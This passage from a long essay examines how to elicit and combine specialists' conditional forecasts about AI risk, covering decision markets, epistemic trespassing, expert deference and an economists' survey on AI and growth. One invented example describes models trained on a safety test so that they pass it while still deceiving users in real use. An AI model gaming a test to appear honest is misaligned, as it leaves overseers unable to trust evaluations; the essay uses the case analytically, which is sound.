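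These remedies would work for the regulation example if the market opened just before the vote. Traders would know whether an incident had occurred, and if one had, prices would be 25% and 50%. But a market today on a vote several years away has the sequence Hanson warns against, and well-informed traders would set prices of 23.5% and 23.0%. The newsletter's defence doesn't help much, because new information normally emerges before a vote on AI regulation. Even just before the vote, legislators might have seen confidential incident reports that no trader had seen.

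*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that prices would be biased even if the market fully controlled the decision. For example, a bailout might help in a recession. If traders believe the market will approve it only when other traders expect a recession, they will treat approval as evidence of a recession, and the market may reject the bailout even though it would help. A market on AI regulation could have the same problem if traders took approval as a sign that other traders expected alignment to be hard. According to the post, the bias is worst when information is scattered among many traders, which is when a market should be most useful.

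The post's real-world evidence is thin. Ford once ran internal markets on whether customers would like proposed car features, conditional on the company testing them. Low-priced features did worse than their prices implied. The post suggests that traders may have taken Ford's decision to test a feature as a sign that it was good. But Ford later told the economists who studied these markets that some of the features never reached customers, which alone could explain the poor results.

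### Deciding at random

A conditional bet measures the effect of a decision if the decision-maker chooses at random, as in a randomised medical trial. It is harder to get honest forecasts without deciding everything at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked, so an expert may gain by influencing the choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes how always taking the action with the best forecast can reward dishonesty, and how giving every action some chance of being chosen can fix this. The less likely an action is to be chosen, the larger the bets on it must be. In one of Dynomight's schemes, an option with a low price goes ahead one time in ten, but with bets ten times as large. The decision-maker must then sometimes take an action that looks worse, a drawback that *Proxy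 Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* that a decision-maker can instead pay a single expert for an honest recommendation. That might be enough for a policymaker, but it would not give a forecaster a probability.

Adding a little randomness while leaving all the bets in force barely corrects the estimates. If a coin toss settled 5% of decisions on AI regulation, the chance of passage would change from 74% to 72.8% if alignment is hard, and from 26% to 27.2% if it is easy. The estimated risk would become 23.2% with regulation and 23.6% without. The law would now appear to reduce risk by less than half a percentage point, when the true reduction is 17.5 points. Hanson suggests instead rejecting at random 5% of the proposals that the market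 would have accepted. He says this should give good estimates for not adopting a proposal, but the estimates for adopting one may still be biased.

Cancelling every bet except those on randomly settled decisions works better. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes that the organiser void 99.9% of markets, whose prices it can then use freely, and make the decisions in the remaining 0.1% by lot. For AI regulation, prices should then settle at 17.5% and 35%. Traders need a reason to study a market that will almost certainly be void, so the organiser offers a thousand times the usual subsidy if the market counts. A $10,000 subsidy becomes a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $10 million, which an insurer could cover for slightly more than $10,000.

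*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that manipulation is cheap when bets count only in the few cases decided by lot. Suppose that 1% of contracts go to one of two bidders by lot, and that for the rest an official picks the bidder with the higher price four times in five. A bad contractor who props up its own price is picked by the official 79% of the time, and its bets count only when it wins by lot, which happens 0.5% of the time. In the discussion under *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, defenders answer that larger stakes would also attract more traders to bet against the manipulator. Another commenter points out that the scheme covers only the decisions of people who agree to it. That seems to rule it out for AI regulation, since no legislature is likely to pass or reject a licensing law by lot. A market on catastrophe may also struggle to attract traders,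 since they may not survive to collect.

### Combinatorial markets and SciCast

In a combinatorial market, traders bet on combinations of answers to many questions, and the market keeps one joint distribution over them all. This suits a composite question because an economist could adjust only the probability of fast deployment given strict regulation and leave the rest to others. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) describes a version that stores the distribution in a Bayesian network. In its example, a trader bets on the correlation between Democratic victories in Ohio and Pennsylvania, as well as on the chance of each.

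Under the payment rule in *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015), a trader who changes a conditional probability from p to x receives b × log(x/p) points if both the condition and the outcome occur, where b is a constant that sets the scale. If only the condition occurs, the trader receives b × log((1 − x)/(1 − p)). If the condition doesn't occur, the bet is void. With b = 100 and natural logarithms, a trader who raises the probability of alignment failure given regulation from 20% to 30% gains about 41 points if regulation passes and alignment fails, and loses about 13 if regulation passes and alignment holds. A trader who believes the 30% figure has an expected gain of nearly 3 points if regulation passes.

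SciCast was a market of this kind for science and technology, run by George Mason University with money from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It had more than 10,000 users, about 800 questions and roughly 200 forecasts a day. Even with only two answers each, 800 questions have 2^800 combinations of answers, so SciCast stored the distribution in pieces. Traders could make a conditional forecast only if the network placed the two questions in the same cluster. In *We can do low treewidth combinatorial prediction markets*, Hanson writes that organisers will have to limit the size of such networks, and that he does not yet have a satisfactory way for users to add and remove links. A trader who saw a connection between a licensing law and a training method could therefore bet on it only if the network already allowed for it.

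IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* reports that SciCast beat accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%. This is encouraging for the market in general, but "up to" gives only the best case, and an overall score doesn't show whether the links between questions helped. Laskey and colleagues found that small cash payments for activity produced large bursts of it, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. They then offered prizes for accuracy, with $2,250 in shopping credit for each of the top 15 forecasters. Such prizes depend on questions that resolve soon, such as whether Amazon would deliver a package by drone before the end of 2017, and few questions about AI catastrophe resolve that quickly.

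Combinatorial markets still don't distinguish between observing an event and causing it. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014) gives the example of honeybees and cherries. If forecasters raise their estimate of honeybee losses, the market automatically lowers its estimate of cherry production. Likewise, news of a poor cherry harvest would raise the estimate of honeybee losses. That is correct for someone who observes the harvest, but cutting down cherry trees wouldn't be evidence that disease had killed the bees. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes replacing cancelled bets with a combined market on decisions and outcomes. This would give traders more ways to bet, but the conditional prices would still estimate what to expect after observing a decision, which can differ from the effect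 of making it.

### How to word the question

In 2022, traders on a play-money platform answered a question that began "Conditional on NATO declaring a No-Fly Zone anywhere in Ukraine" and asked about a nuclear launch that year. They put the probability at 18%. From the platform's other prices, 5% for a declaration and 6% for a launch, Dynomight calculated the probability of a launch without a declaration as (0.06 − 0.05 × 0.18)/0.95, or 5.4%. A no-fly zone could start a war between NATO and Russia, but a declaration could also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought. The phrase "conditional on" leaves it unclear whether to count the second effect, but under the payment rule traders should count it, because the bet stands only if NATO makes the declaration for its own reasons.

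Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises about power-seeking AI, so their conditions have to be read as seeing. A survey has no payment rule, so its wording has to make clear whether a condition means seeing or doing. If a survey asks machine-learning researchers for the risk of alignment failure "if strict regulation passes", two people with identical views could answer 23.5% and 17.5% because they read the condition differently. To ask about seeing, the survey could say, "Suppose you learn in 2030 that strict regulation has passed, and you learn nothing else." To ask about doing, it could say that a lottery unconnected with AI had put the law into force.

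The survey could also state whether a serious incident has occurred. In the worked example, researchers would then answer 25% for regulation after an incident and 10% for regulation without one, whichever way they read the question. The political scientist would estimate the chance that the law passes in each case. This doubles the number of questions, and it works only if the difficulty of alignment affects the law solely through incidents. The variable added to the question must also come before the law. If regulation reduces the risk by making developers test more, a question that holds the amount of testing fixed will again make the law look useless.

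## Whether a specialist is an expert on a conditional that reaches into another field

Careful wording tells a machine-learning researcher what to estimate, but she may still not know enough to estimate it. A sceptic could argue that nobody does:

1. To judge P(A | B), a specialist has to judge everything that affects A and that B either changes or leaves open.
2. If A is alignment failure and B is a law, some of those things belong to other fields.
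3. Competence in one field does not guarantee competence in another.
4. P(A | B) may therefore lie outside the expertise of the specialist who studies A, the specialist who studies B, and everybody else.

A specialist can estimate P(A | B) without judging everything relevant to A. She can ignore any factor that makes no difference to the probability of A once B is given, and she can use a good statistical record in place of an understanding of causes. A doctor who knows from a large trial how many patients recover on a drug can give P(recovery | drug) without knowing how the drug works. But nobody has a comparable record of societies that built advanced AI with and without licensing laws, so the researcher has to reason from causes, including those outside her field.

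How much of a conditional lies outside a specialist's field depends on the condition. The risk if developers use ten times more computing power looks like a mostly technical matter, while the risk under strict regulation depends on what inspectors do in practice. The sceptic's conclusion follows from the premises, but it is only that a specialist may not be an expert on such a conditional. Some people know two fields, and a group can know things that none of its members knows. How far competence carries over from one field to another is still disputed, as is whether colleagues can supply the missing knowledge.

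### Trespassing and hybridized questions

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) describes experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, and an expert in it as someone with enough evidence to answer them reliably and enough skill to interpret it. A hybridized question is one that needs evidence, skills or both from two or more fields. One example is the question of what killed the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on.

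The chance of alignment failure under strict regulation fits the definition well. The evidence includes experiments on AI systems and the record of how agencies enforce laws, and few people can interpret both.

Ballantyne argues that a specialist who notices she has answered a hybridized question has a reason to lower her confidence. She knows she formed her judgment without some of the relevant evidence, or without the skill to weigh it. She can't infer from this problem with her method whether her answer is too high or too low. Ballantyne leaves open how much she should lower her confidence.

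A specialist can express less confidence in a probability by giving a range. The specialist who put the risk under fast deployment at 10% with strict regulation and 40% with lax regulation could answer "between 10% and 40%" without forecasting the law. But each end of that range may itself be an average over good and poor funding for safety research. If the 10% combines 5% and 25%, and the 40% combines 30% and 70%, the range widens to between 5% and 70%, which is honest but hardly any use to someone who needs a total.

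A specialist who wants to keep her confidence could claim that the other field is screened off, meaning that it has nothing relevant to add. Ballantyne replies that an outsider can learn this only by asking insiders or becoming one. On this view, the machine-learning researcher would have to consult a political scientist, or become one, before she could set political science aside.

The specialist could also say that her own evidence settles the matter. People who are nearly certain of doom, or of safety, need political forecasts least, because regulation barely changes their answer. But Ballantyne asks why a debate would continue if somebody had conclusive evidence, and the debate about alignment does continue.

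Ballantyne finds that psychological studies of how well skills transfer give little support to the most tempting defence, that good reasoning works anywhere. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth, but the new task was similar to the old one. In another study, professional historians explained documents about the Battle of Lexington better than high school students did, but specialists in American history did better than other historians. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same structure.

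In another experiment, researchers told children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. About three quarters of the children gave a number. This should worry anyone who collects probabilities, because specialists may also give a number when they have no basis for one.

On this evidence, a machine-learning researcher's knowledge of how safety tests fail would probably help them assess a law that requires such tests, but it would help much less in judging whether the agency will get the money to hire inspectors. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives a similar example from the pandemic: someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve typically can't assess whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs.

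Some critics think Ballantyne is too strict. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, although they must also know how and to whom to defer. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) credits trespassers with some significant discoveries in the history of science. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never shows trespassing to be bad for society on balance. These are fair points about science as a whole, where bold outsiders can be useful even if most are wrong, because other people test their ideas. They give less support to an outsider's single probability estimate that goes straight into a calculation.

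### Whether "if" keeps a specialist inside her field

Ballantyne makes a more relevant exception in a footnote, for a cautious expert who says only that if another field shows p to be true, then q follows. Ballantyne treats such claims as part of the expert's own field because the expert doesn't have to assert p. If this exception covers conditional estimates, the sceptic is wrong, and the machine-learning researcher can estimate the risk under strict regulation without leaving their field.

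But Ballantyne adopts this view only "for present purposes", and the sentence he footnotes suggests the opposite. It describes philosophers who stop claiming to know whether humans are free, since neuroscience bears on that, and ask only whether freedom is compatible with determinism. They are in effect asking a conditional question, whether people could be free if determinism were true. Ballantyne argues that theories about laws of nature and experiments on people's intuitions bear on this narrower question too, so it is also hybridized.

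A conditional seems to fall within an expert's field only if its condition provides all the information the expert needs from outside that field, as the particle count does for List's physiologist.

*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that witnesses in court do not avoid trespassing merely by saying they aren't speaking as experts. An "if" can work like that disclaimer when the researcher says she is only supposing the law passes, but then relies on her own guess about how well the agency will enforce it.

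### Exceptions that only insiders know

Even when a specialist stays inside her field, outsiders may not be able to use her answer. Elijah Millgram argues this in his book *The Great Endarkenment*. *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy* (Nguyen 2018) summarises his argument with the example of shielding for a nuclear reactor, where the premises come from particle physics, chemists draw the inferences, and the conclusion belongs to nuclear engineering. Nobody controls the whole argument. Every argument has defeaters, facts that would cancel it, and Millgram thinks people lose the ability to recognise them when an argument runs through several fields.

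He adds that fields differ in what they count as a good argument, and calls their members "logical aliens" to one another. In *Are you Serious?*, his reply to critics, Millgram (2018) observes that philosophers build arguments out of conditionals, while historians often use "if" in a sense that isn't conditional. According to Crooked Timber's *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I* (2023), specialists also increasingly struggle to evaluate one another's work within disciplines. If so, "machine-learning researcher" may be too broad a description of anybody's expertise.

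An invented example shows how this could go wrong for AI policy. A safety team reports that a new training method cuts deceptive behaviour from 20% of test runs to 2%. A policy analyst concludes that a law requiring the method, with the team's test as a condition of release, would cut deception by 90%. One of the twenty limitations listed in the team's paper is that the result holds only if developers have not trained the model on the test, since a model can learn to pass a test without becoming more honest.

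The law would give every developer a reason to do that. Suppose 70% of them do, and their models then deceive people 15% of the time in real use. The average rate under the law would be 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 2% = 11.1%, so deception would fall by less than half.

Anyone who has both the 70% and the 15% can easily calculate this. But the team knows about the exception and doesn't know that the law would trigger it, while the analyst understands the developers' incentives and doesn't know that they affect the result. If someone asked the analyst how likely developers are to use the method under the law, and the team how often models trained with it deceive people, both could answer correctly within their own fields and the combined estimate would still be 2%.

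The philosopher John Hardwig argued that much of science depends on trust, because research has become too large for any one person to check. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* reports that he described this dependence as an appeal to an expert's intellectual authority. In a big experiment, somebody is responsible for each part, and the people who build the next part usually find out if it doesn't fit. The safety team and the analyst both deserve trust in Hardwig's sense, since they are honest and good at their jobs, but nobody is responsible for the step between them, from the law to the reliability of the test.

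Nguyen is more hopeful than Millgram about judging fields from outside. Some fields have a litmus test, a kind of success that anybody can recognise. People who can't follow aeronautical engineering can still see that planes stay in the air. Trust can also extend from one field to another. If nuclear reactors work, and their designers rely on theoretical physics, people have a reason to trust theoretical physicists.

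Machine learning has a litmus test of this sort, because its products work. But Millgram replies that outsiders don't know which parts of physics nuclear engineers use, and a working reactor is no evidence for string theory. A working chatbot is likewise good evidence that its developers can build chatbots, but weak evidence that they can tell whether a much more capable system would pursue aims of its own.

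Heather Douglas, another commentator on Millgram's book, proposes in *Resisting the great endarkenment* a fuller account of what expertise requires. According to Millgram, she holds that experts should explain themselves to nonspecialists where success isn't obvious. He doubts this is enough. When he presents a philosophical argument to bright students, they keep finding objections until he changes the subject, and it takes long experience to tell which ones matter. The policy analyst has the same difficulty. She can read the explanation in the list of twenty limitations but can't tell that one item ruins her plan.

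Millgram's alternative is to look for problems that recur across several fields, trace them to a shared source, and change what the fields take from one another. He calls the goal "refractive equilibrium", because results change as they cross from one field to another, like light entering water. This could work for a discipline with many users and quick feedback. Estimates of AI catastrophe have few users so far, and it would take a catastrophe to reveal the worst mistakes.

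### Weighing evidence that other people supply

A different reply to the sceptic starts from a distinction by the philosopher Ned Hall. Some people are experts because they have more information than others. Hall calls them database experts, and a weather forecaster with access to satellite pictures is one. Others are analyst experts, who are better at judging what a given body of information supports. Someone who defers to an analyst doesn't adopt her overall probability, since she may lack facts that he has. He adopts her conditional probability, given everything he knows:

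P(A), for him = P(A | E), for her

where E is all his evidence. A pathologist can give a detective a useful opinion about a cause of death even if the detective knows much more about the case, provided that he tells her what he knows.

Someone combining specialist estimates wants the political scientist to provide the facts about the law and the machine-learning researcher to judge what they imply for alignment. This works only if the researcher is good at weighing legal facts, which skill at weighing experiments doesn't guarantee. She might learn, for example, that inspectors may enter a data centre without notice, and have no idea how much this changes what developers do.

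The assembler can try to solve this by describing the condition in terms the alignment researcher knows. "Strict regulation passes" becomes "developers test each new system for six months, outside testers have full access to it, and nobody steals a copy." The researcher can then answer within her own field, but whoever writes the description must know which facts matter to alignment and which of those the law would produce. If the writer of the deception example had left out whether developers train on the test, the researcher would have given a sound estimate for a different question from the one intended.

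So a fuller description moves the problem to whoever writes it, although I think "moves" undersells what the assembler gains.

 

Seeing that a fact matters is easier than saying how much, and other people can check a written description for omissions. The researcher can also ask the analyst for facts she lacks. If she asks whether developers will see the test in advance, the analyst can answer at once, and together they find the exception that neither would have found alone.

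Ballantyne likewise recommends collaborating with a colleague from the other field, which he compares to an easement, a legal right to cross someone else's land. An answer becomes more reasonable to hold if the colleague tests it and finds it sound. He admits that an outsider may not be able to tell whether the colleague represents the field well. *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023) argues that collaborators who speak outside their own expertise can sometimes help joint work, though they can also seriously hamper it.

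A description that removed all the uncertainty would make the researcher redundant. If it stated that AI systems had escaped human control and were causing serious harm, anyone could give the probability of alignment failure. The hard part would then be estimating the probability of that description under the law, which is the original question again. A useful description has to stop before the outcome, and where it stops determines how much of the work falls to each field.

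### Learning a field without practising it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a reason to doubt that it is so hard for specialists to understand another field. They describe "interactional expertise", the ability to discuss a field as its members do and to share their judgments without being able to do the research. Collins acquired it by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test, physicists in the field read answers written by him and by one of their colleagues, and could not reliably tell them apart.

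A political scientist who had spent that long among alignment researchers might well have spotted the problem with the test in the deception example. But such immersion can help with AI catastrophe more generally only if the newcomer has access to the conversations in which specialists form their judgments, and some of these take place inside companies. The field must also have settled judgments to learn. Where alignment researchers disagree as deeply as Bostrom and Goertzel do, a fluent outsider can learn the arguments but still has to decide who is right. Collins's test is limited evidence because it used questions that physicists could already answer. Talking like a specialist about existing results is a different skill from judging how a future system will behave under a law that doesn't exist yet.

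Few people make the effort to learn a second field. Ballantyne gives the example of Al Mele, a philosopher who learned enough neuroscience to assess its bearing on free will, but calls his response far from ordinary. He also warns that people who know a little about a field may feel confident without being able to notice their mistakes. An assembler could guard against this by repeating Collins's test, with alignment researchers judging the answers of the political scientists who hope to advise them. Even someone fluent in two fields covers only one link, and estimating the probability of alignment failure given both regulation and deployment pace takes some knowledge of three fields.

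### Deferring to two specialists at once

If several specialists are competent to judge the same conditional, the assembler has to decide how to combine their estimates. In *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, Gallow proves that a natural way of doing so is impossible. Suppose the political scientist and the economist will each say that strict regulation has either a 30% or a 60% chance if deployment is fast. The assembler plans to adopt a specialist's figure if she hears from only one of them, and to average the two figures if she hears from both.

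She then hears 30% from the political scientist, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the economist will say 60%. After hearing both, her own figure will be 30% with probability 0.6, or 45% with probability 0.4. By the law of total probability, her present figure should be the weighted average of these, which is 36%. She can adopt the political scientist's 30%, as she had intended, only if she is certain that the economist will agree.

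Gallow's proof covers any set of possible forecasts and any fixed weights. Let X and Y be the two specialists' figures. The assembler's intentions imply that, whatever X turns out to be, she expects Y to equal it on average, and the other way round. It follows that E[XY] = E[X²] = E[Y²], where E stands for the expected value, and therefore

E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] − 2E[XY] + E[Y²] = 0

The expected squared difference is zero only if the assembler is certain that the specialists agree. Gallow's preferred solution is that she may defer to neither specialist individually when she plans to use both. She could also rank them, always adopting the political scientist's view of the law and using the economist's only as a clue to it. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the result to a larger class of ways to combine forecasts. They also point out that Gallow's conditions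 oddly make trust in one expert depend on the features of the other.

The result does not apply directly to specialists who are responsible for different variables. The assembler can take P(strict) from the political scientist, and the risk of failure with and without strict regulation from the machine-learning researcher. Any three numbers between 0 and 1 define a joint distribution, so she can defer to both without contradiction. The conflict returns only if both specialists answer the same question, for example because the researcher's figures implicitly include a forecast of the law.

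Figures that fit together can still be wrong if the specialists have different information. In the earlier example where legislators react to incidents, suppose the political scientist knows whether a serious incident has occurred and the researcher doesn't. The political scientist gives regulation a 90% chance after an incident and a 10% chance otherwise. The researcher puts the risk at 23.5% if regulation passes and 23.0% if it doesn't. Combining their answers gives a total risk of 23.45% after an incident and 23.05% without one. The correct figures are 27.5% and 19%, because an incident is also evidence that alignment is hard.

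Both specialists answered correctly on the information they had. Following Hall's rule would have avoided the error, because the assembler would have included everything she knew in the condition, including the political scientist's forecast. Told that he gave the law a 90% chance of passing, the researcher could have inferred that an incident had occurred and revised her figures to 25% and 50%, but only if she knew how legislators react to incidents.

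## What specialists answered when asked conditional questions about AI

Specialists do answer conditional questions about AI when researchers ask them, despite doubts about their competence to do so. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put such questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. The survey is about growth and jobs rather than catastrophe, but it has the same structure as the regulation example. AI's effect on output and employment is a question for economists, but their answer depends on how capable AI becomes, which is a question for AI researchers.

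The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished it, and 121 of those met the criteria for the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and continent.

All respondents read the same three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counts as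 capable of a task only if it does the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

For each scenario, respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would call it the best overall match. They then forecast each economic outcome four times, once for each of the three scenarios and once unconditionally.

### What economists expect from rapid progress

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. The median economist forecast that the American economy would grow 3.3% a year in 2025–2029 and 3.5% a year in 2045–2049 if AI progress was rapid. The unconditional forecast was 2.5% a year for both periods. By 2050, the faster growth would make the economy about 25% larger than under the unconditional forecast.

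With rapid progress, the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who work or look for work) would also fall from about 62% now to 55% in 2050. The richest tenth of households would hold 80% of all wealth, a share last seen in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers. No group's median growth forecast was close to the 30% a year that some writers on AI discuss.

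Karger and colleagues also estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate. Labor force participation falls by 7 percentage points by 2050 in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 in the slow one. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI, which is about 11 million people in a population of 270 million adults, and round this down to 10 million. But they caution that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways. The estimates are conditional on seeing a scenario happen, not on making it happen, so the difference between two scenarios isn't a clean measure of what AI causes.

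### Whether the answers fit together

By the law of total probability, a respondent's unconditional expectation should equal the average of their three conditional expectations, weighted by the probability the respondent gives each scenario. The table shows a rough test of this with the published figures, weighting the economists' median forecasts by their average probabilities.

| Economists' forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Unconditional answer |
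|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |

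The match is good except in the last row. It is less impressive than it looks, because Karger and colleagues checked for conditional forecasts that contradicted the unconditional one and invited those respondents to revise them. The test is also inexact, because medians don't average the way means do.

The AI experts' conditional and unconditional answers fit together less well. Their weighted average for growth in 2045–2049 is about 3.7%, but their unconditional median is 3.0%. Skewed forecasts could explain the gap, because a few very high figures raise a mean more than a median. The experts may also consider fast growth when a scenario mentions it but partly overlook it otherwise.

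For some outcomes, respondents gave a 10th and a 90th percentile as well as a median, both unconditionally and for the rapid scenario. This allows a stricter test, because the ranges can contradict each other even when the medians agree. Suppose somebody gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects growth in that case to have a standard deviation of 2 points, but gives an unconditional standard deviation of only 1 point. The rapid scenario alone then contributes at least 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to an overall variance of 1. The other scenarios would need a negative variance, which is impossible.

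Karger and colleagues found contradictions of this kind in 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts according to their text, but in about 6% to 16% according to their table. For growth in 2045–2049, the table shows contradictions in 9% of superforecasters' forecasts and 41% of the public's. Some of these contradictions may come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers. Still, most economists gave conditional and unconditional forecasts that could both be true, which is the minimum needed to combine them.

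### Where the economists' uncertainty lies

Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about AI and not about economics. If he is right, an economist who received a reliable forecast of AI capabilities would have little left to argue about. Karger and colleagues tested this with the law of total variance. If Y is growth and S is the scenario,

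Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the uncertainty about growth that remains once the scenario is known. The second comes from differences in expected growth between scenarios. Each term splits into the uncertainty individual economists express and the disagreement between them. The shares for growth in 2025–2029 are as follows.

| | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement between economists | Total |
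|---|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% | 94.9% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Economists thus disagree far more about what AI of a given capability would do to growth (16.1%) than about how capable it will be (0.3%). Nearly all of the 5.2% share between scenarios comes from individual economists being unsure which scenario will happen, and would remain if they all gave the same probabilities. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a Twitter thread that gives the 5.2% figure but wrongly attributes all of it to disagreement about AI capabilities.

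The share is so small partly because the forecasters consider rapid progress unlikely and expect it to add only about one point of growth. The researchers had ranges only for the unconditional and rapid cases, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios. With two scenarios, the variance between them is p(1 − p)D², where p is the probability of rapid progress and D is the difference in expected growth. On the median forecasts, D is about 0.97 points, which gives 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.97² ≈ 0.113. The total variance is 1.494², or about 2.23, so the share is about 5.1%.

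Merging the two scenarios hides some of the disagreement about AI, since the middle half of economists gave the slow scenario probabilities from 17% to 60%. Treating all three scenarios separately, again with the median forecasts, raises the share between scenarios from 5.1% to about 8.5%. If economists gave rapid progress a 50% chance, the two-scenario share would be about 8%, and neither change comes close to reversing the result.

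A more serious worry is that the researchers limited extreme values, counting growth above 10% as 10%. A few respondents forecast much more than that, and capabilities make the greatest difference in their forecasts. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented forecasters. One expects growth of 8% with rapid progress and 2% without it, and gives rapid progress a 40% chance. The other expects 6% and 2.4%, and gives rapid progress a 10% chance. The share between scenarios is then 89%, and disagreement about capabilities accounts for more of the variance than disagreement about effects. Cunningham's view could therefore be right about a population in which many people expect explosive growth, though few of the economists in this sample do.

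A perfect forecast of AI capabilities would do little to reduce the participating economists' uncertainty about growth. The standard deviation of their pooled growth forecast is 1.49 points. It would fall to 1.36 if they learned that progress will be slow or moderate, and rise to 1.98 if they learned that it will be rapid. They also disagree more in the long run. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement within a scenario accounts for 40% of the variance in economists' forecasts and 62% in AI experts'.

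The scenario does not specify most of the outside variables. The economists' written explanations mention slow adoption, trade wars, ageing, immigration, the supply of energy and chips, and government reactions. Forecasting some of these, such as trade wars and regulation, falls outside economics. An economist who answers "3.5% if progress is rapid" has averaged over all these variables, using weights that nobody else can see.

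### Whether respondents accepted the premise

Growth of 3.5% and unemployment of 6% seem modest for a world in which machines beat people at most tasks. One criticism is that respondents didn't fully accept the rapid scenario and answered for a milder one. If so, they estimated outcomes under a different condition, as did the specialist in the earlier example who took "strict regulation" to mean licensing.

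Several of the answers support the suspicion. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. More than a third of work hours would then still be unassisted twenty years after AI had overtaken most workers. The sector forecasts are odd too. AI outperforms every paralegal and clerk in the rapid scenario, yet the forecast share of business and analytical jobs in 2050 falls only from 22% to 20% when rapid progress is assumed, while that of skilled trade and industrial jobs falls from 11% to 8%.

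Respondents also sorted ten occupations by expected job growth, first unconditionally and then assuming the rapid scenario. Assuming the rapid scenario made no statistically significant difference. Economists also did not become noticeably more pessimistic about the occupations that an earlier study had rated as most exposed to AI (the correlation was only about −0.1). This is a weak test, because that study rated exposure to language models but not to robots, and each respondent saw less than a quarter of the occupations.

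The low figures could also be sincere, since someone can fully accept the premise and still expect AI to take a long time to affect the economy. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and that regulation or social norms could delay its use. Many economists pointed out that electricity and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity, and one wrote that power plants and robots would have to be built first.

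Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the forecasts of growth after 2030. If it holds growth down at first, growth should pick up later, but the economists' median for the rapid scenario rises only from 3.3% to 3.5% over twenty years. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor finds rising growth rates more plausible than falling ones and concludes that his own figure for the late 2040s should have been higher. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents may have relied too much on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions.

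They also admit that respondents may have pictured different things. Those who departed from the text mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The researchers take this consistency as a sign that ambiguity did little harm. But respondents who leave out the robots reject half of the premise, and if only some do so, the variance decomposition counts their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Of the 16.1% for growth in 2025–2029, 5.6 points come from the rapid scenario and 10.5 from the other two, where the premise is much easier to accept. So even if every disagreement about the rapid scenario were a misunderstanding, most of the 16.1% would remain.

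### Which field to ask

The effect of rapid AI progress on growth is a hybridized question in Ballantyne's sense. Economists know how economies absorb new technology, and computer scientists have a better idea of what the scenario would involve. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI specialists, economists and others, asked its members a shorter version of the questions. Karger and colleagues report each group's median answers.

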